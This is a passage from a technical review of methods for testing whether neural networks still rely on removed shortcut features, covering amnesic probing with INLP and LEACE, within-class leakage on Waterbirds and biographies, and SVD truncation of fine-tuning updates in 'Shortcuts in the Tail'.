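| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the starts of phrases fairly well from one layer of BERT, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction, so BERT apparently does not use it at that layer to predict words. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasure hurt word prediction.

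Elazar and colleagues also gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its last step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the relations.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found more of this collateral damage in their replication, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of three properties. For fine parts of speech, INLP had needed 765 projections, and BERT's representations have only 768 dimensions. LEACE removed 45 directions and lowered word accuracy to 71.0%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 94.0%. BERT does seem to use parts of speech, but much less than the original drop to 12.3% suggested.

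The opposite mistake is to erase too little, as many researchers do when they delete only the single direction that their probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained new probes after such deletions, and the new probes recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. Suppose the representation contains a label twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Deleting that entry disables the old probe, but a new one can read the second. If the model also reads the first entry, its performance collapses although the information is still there. If it reads the second, its performance does not change, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not need the label. When Jiang removed directions until linear probes failed, the accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71% and 89% in relative terms. Random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

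A tester who uses amnesic probing on a repaired model should first check that a new probe fails after the erasure. If the output then stays the same, the model probably does not rely on what that kind of probe can read. A change in the output suggests that the model still uses the cue only if it is larger than the change from erasing random directions and larger than the change in a clean model. Kumar and colleagues point out that their clean classifiers would fail an amnesic test, because erasure with INLP lowered the classifiers' accuracy even though they had never used the cue. If the tester can edit the input, changing only the cue avoids most of these problems.

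### Leakage within each class

When cue and label are correlated, a probe's overall accuracy can overstate or understate how well a network represents the cue. If a network represented only the bird, a probe could still guess the background correctly for 95% of the Waterbirds training images. But no probe could predict the background from the earlier representation r = cs, the product of bird (c) and background (s), even though r contains information about the background. Among waterbirds, c is 1 and r equals s, so a probe can predict the background perfectly.

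In October 2026, Pont and Garth measured leakage within each class in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* by training a separate linear probe on the examples of each task label. The leakage score is calculated by doubling the probe's balanced accuracy and subtracting one, so 0% means the probe does no better than chance and 100% means it predicts perfectly. The table covers Waterbirds and a set of biographies of surgeons and nurses in which the concept to erase is gender.

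| Probe | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after LEACE | Biographies, before | Biographies, after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all examples | 80.2% | below 10% | 98.5% | below 10% |
| Linear, within each class | 85.7% | 72.4% | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Neural network, all examples | 79.8% | 74.6% | 98.9% | 98.1% |

The usual linear test indicated that LEACE had removed nearly all the information about background and gender. But within each class, a linear probe could still identify a bird's background with 86% balanced accuracy, and the gender of a surgeon or nurse almost every time.

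The class proportions explain part of this. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with water show a waterbird, compared with 1.6% of those with land. By the same calculation as for the chest tubes, a linear score after LEACE must be about 0.84d lower over water than over land within each kind of bird, where d is the average difference in score between waterbirds and landbirds over the same background. That difference reveals the background and leaves a waterbird over water only 0.16d above a landbird over land. This fits another of Pont and Garth's results, in which LEACE lowered the worst-group accuracy of a refitted bird classifier from 56.5% to 13.7%.

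Pont and Garth's own method first trains a small network to separate the concept from the task and only then applies an eraser. With LEACE as the eraser, worst-group accuracy rose to 74.5%, but a neural network probe still found 78.6% leakage. The classifier's behaviour improved a great deal even though the background was still easy to detect. They therefore claim better task performance at the same linear leakage, not complete removal.

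### The protocol applied to "Shortcuts in the Tail"

In June 2026, Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, proposed a repair that needs no retraining. For each weight matrix in a fine-tuned language model, they compute the change due to fine-tuning, ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base. Singular value decomposition then writes this change as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part measures how far an input vector points in the direction v_i, multiplies this by the strength σ_i and adds that much of the vector u_i to the output. Sun and Troitskii sort the parts by strength, keep the strongest k, discard the rest (the tail) and add those k parts to the base weights.

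Suppose the update has two parts, one that responds to insults with strength 3 and a shortcut that responds to the mention of a minority with strength 1. Keeping only the stronger part preserves the response to insults and removes the shortcut. If the strengths were reversed, the same operation would keep the shortcut instead. The method therefore works only if fine-tuning puts shortcuts mostly in the weaker parts.

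They tested it on three chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four datasets: CivilComments, MultiNLI, FEVER and QQP, a collection of question pairs in which word overlap is a shortcut for judging whether two questions mean the same. They measured the gap between accuracy on examples where the shortcut works and accuracy on those where it fails. Keeping 5% to 20% of the parts reduced this gap by 23% to 68% in the twelve combinations of model and dataset, with a loss of less than two points of overall accuracy. (Their abstract mentions a reduction of up to five times, or 80%, which is more than any of these results.)

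The small loss in overall accuracy mostly rules out the possibility that the gap shrank only because accuracy fell where the shortcut works. If both kinds of example count equally, accuracy where the shortcut fails is the overall accuracy minus half the gap. So if the gap shrinks by 20 points and overall accuracy falls by 2, accuracy where the shortcut fails rises by 8.

In Sun and Troitskii's controls on CivilComments, keeping the weakest parts or a random selection gave a worse trade-off between gap and accuracy. So did LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that limits the update to a few parts from the start. These results suggest that the parts' order of strength matters and that keeping fewer of them is not enough by itself.

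For another control, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training data. The fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 51% on balanced test reviews, with a gap of 83 points. With 5% of the parts kept, its accuracy rose to 87% and the gap shrank to about 4 points. The base model had an accuracy of 88% and a gap of nearly zero, so truncation had mostly undone the fine-tuning. They had predicted this because they thought the marker was the only thing to learn. But the model could also have learned from the reviews' ordinary words, even though the marker was the easiest signal.

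The marker experiment also suggests a rival explanation for the main results, which is that truncation may partly work by moving a model back towards its less biased base. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that any of their reductions could be a mixture of this and selective removal. Their highest priority for future work is to probe the strong and weak parts directly. Another useful control would be to multiply the whole update by a constant below one, chosen so that accuracy falls as much as it does under truncation, and then compare the gaps.

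The evidence supports the claim that truncation narrows the gap in these models and datasets with a small loss of accuracy. It only partly supports the claim that the method needs no group labels. Truncation itself needs none, but the published figures use the share of the parts that reduced the gap most within the accuracy limit, and finding that share requires group labels. Because the share was chosen on the evaluation data, the results are probably also somewhat better than they would be on new data.

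It does not show that the shortcut is gone, or that the shortcut was in the tail. On the four natural datasets, nobody has yet changed only the cue, for example by replacing the group that a comment mentions, or tested the models on comments from another website. The paper gives no accuracy for the worst group. It also reports no results from refitting the output layer or from probes before and after truncation, so the cue may be as readable as it was before. Another missing test is fine-tuning the truncated model on biased data. The base model would be a convenient but imperfect control for this test, since its pretraining text may contain the same associations.

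### Limits of the protocol

No finite set of tests can prove that a shortcut is absent, because the next probe or prompt might reveal it, but tests can limit how common the old behaviour is likely to be. If none of n independently chosen prompts brings it back, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean answers imply a rate below about 1%. This limit applies only to prompts chosen in the same way, so it doesn't cover someone deliberately searching for a trigger. Testers who run such a search need to state which kinds of probe they used, how many training examples and fine-tuning steps they used, and how many attempts people made to make the fix fail.

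Enough fine-tuning can teach a model almost anything, including a shortcut it never had. The protocol therefore compares how quickly the repaired model and a control that never had the shortcut learn to use it. If a repaired bird classifier returns to the background rule after 50 steps and the control needs 400, some trace of the rule survived. If both need about 400, the repaired classifier relearns the shortcut no faster than the control, on those images and with that training method.

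A more fundamental objection is that zero information is the wrong target when the cue belongs in the input. In the earlier example from Guerner and colleagues, removing all information about grammatical number would also erase the choice between "goes" and "walk". They instead calculate what the rest of the representation would reveal about number if it varied independently of the part that encodes number, so a correlation in the text does not count as a failed erasure.

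For the bird classifier, a tester can measure how much the output changes when only the background changes, and whether the background is easier to read from the network than from one that never learned the shortcut. The network can pass both tests and still contain some information about the background. Testing for any recovery beyond what a model that never saw the information could achieve is appropriate only when the prompt does not contain that information, as with a memorised telephone number.
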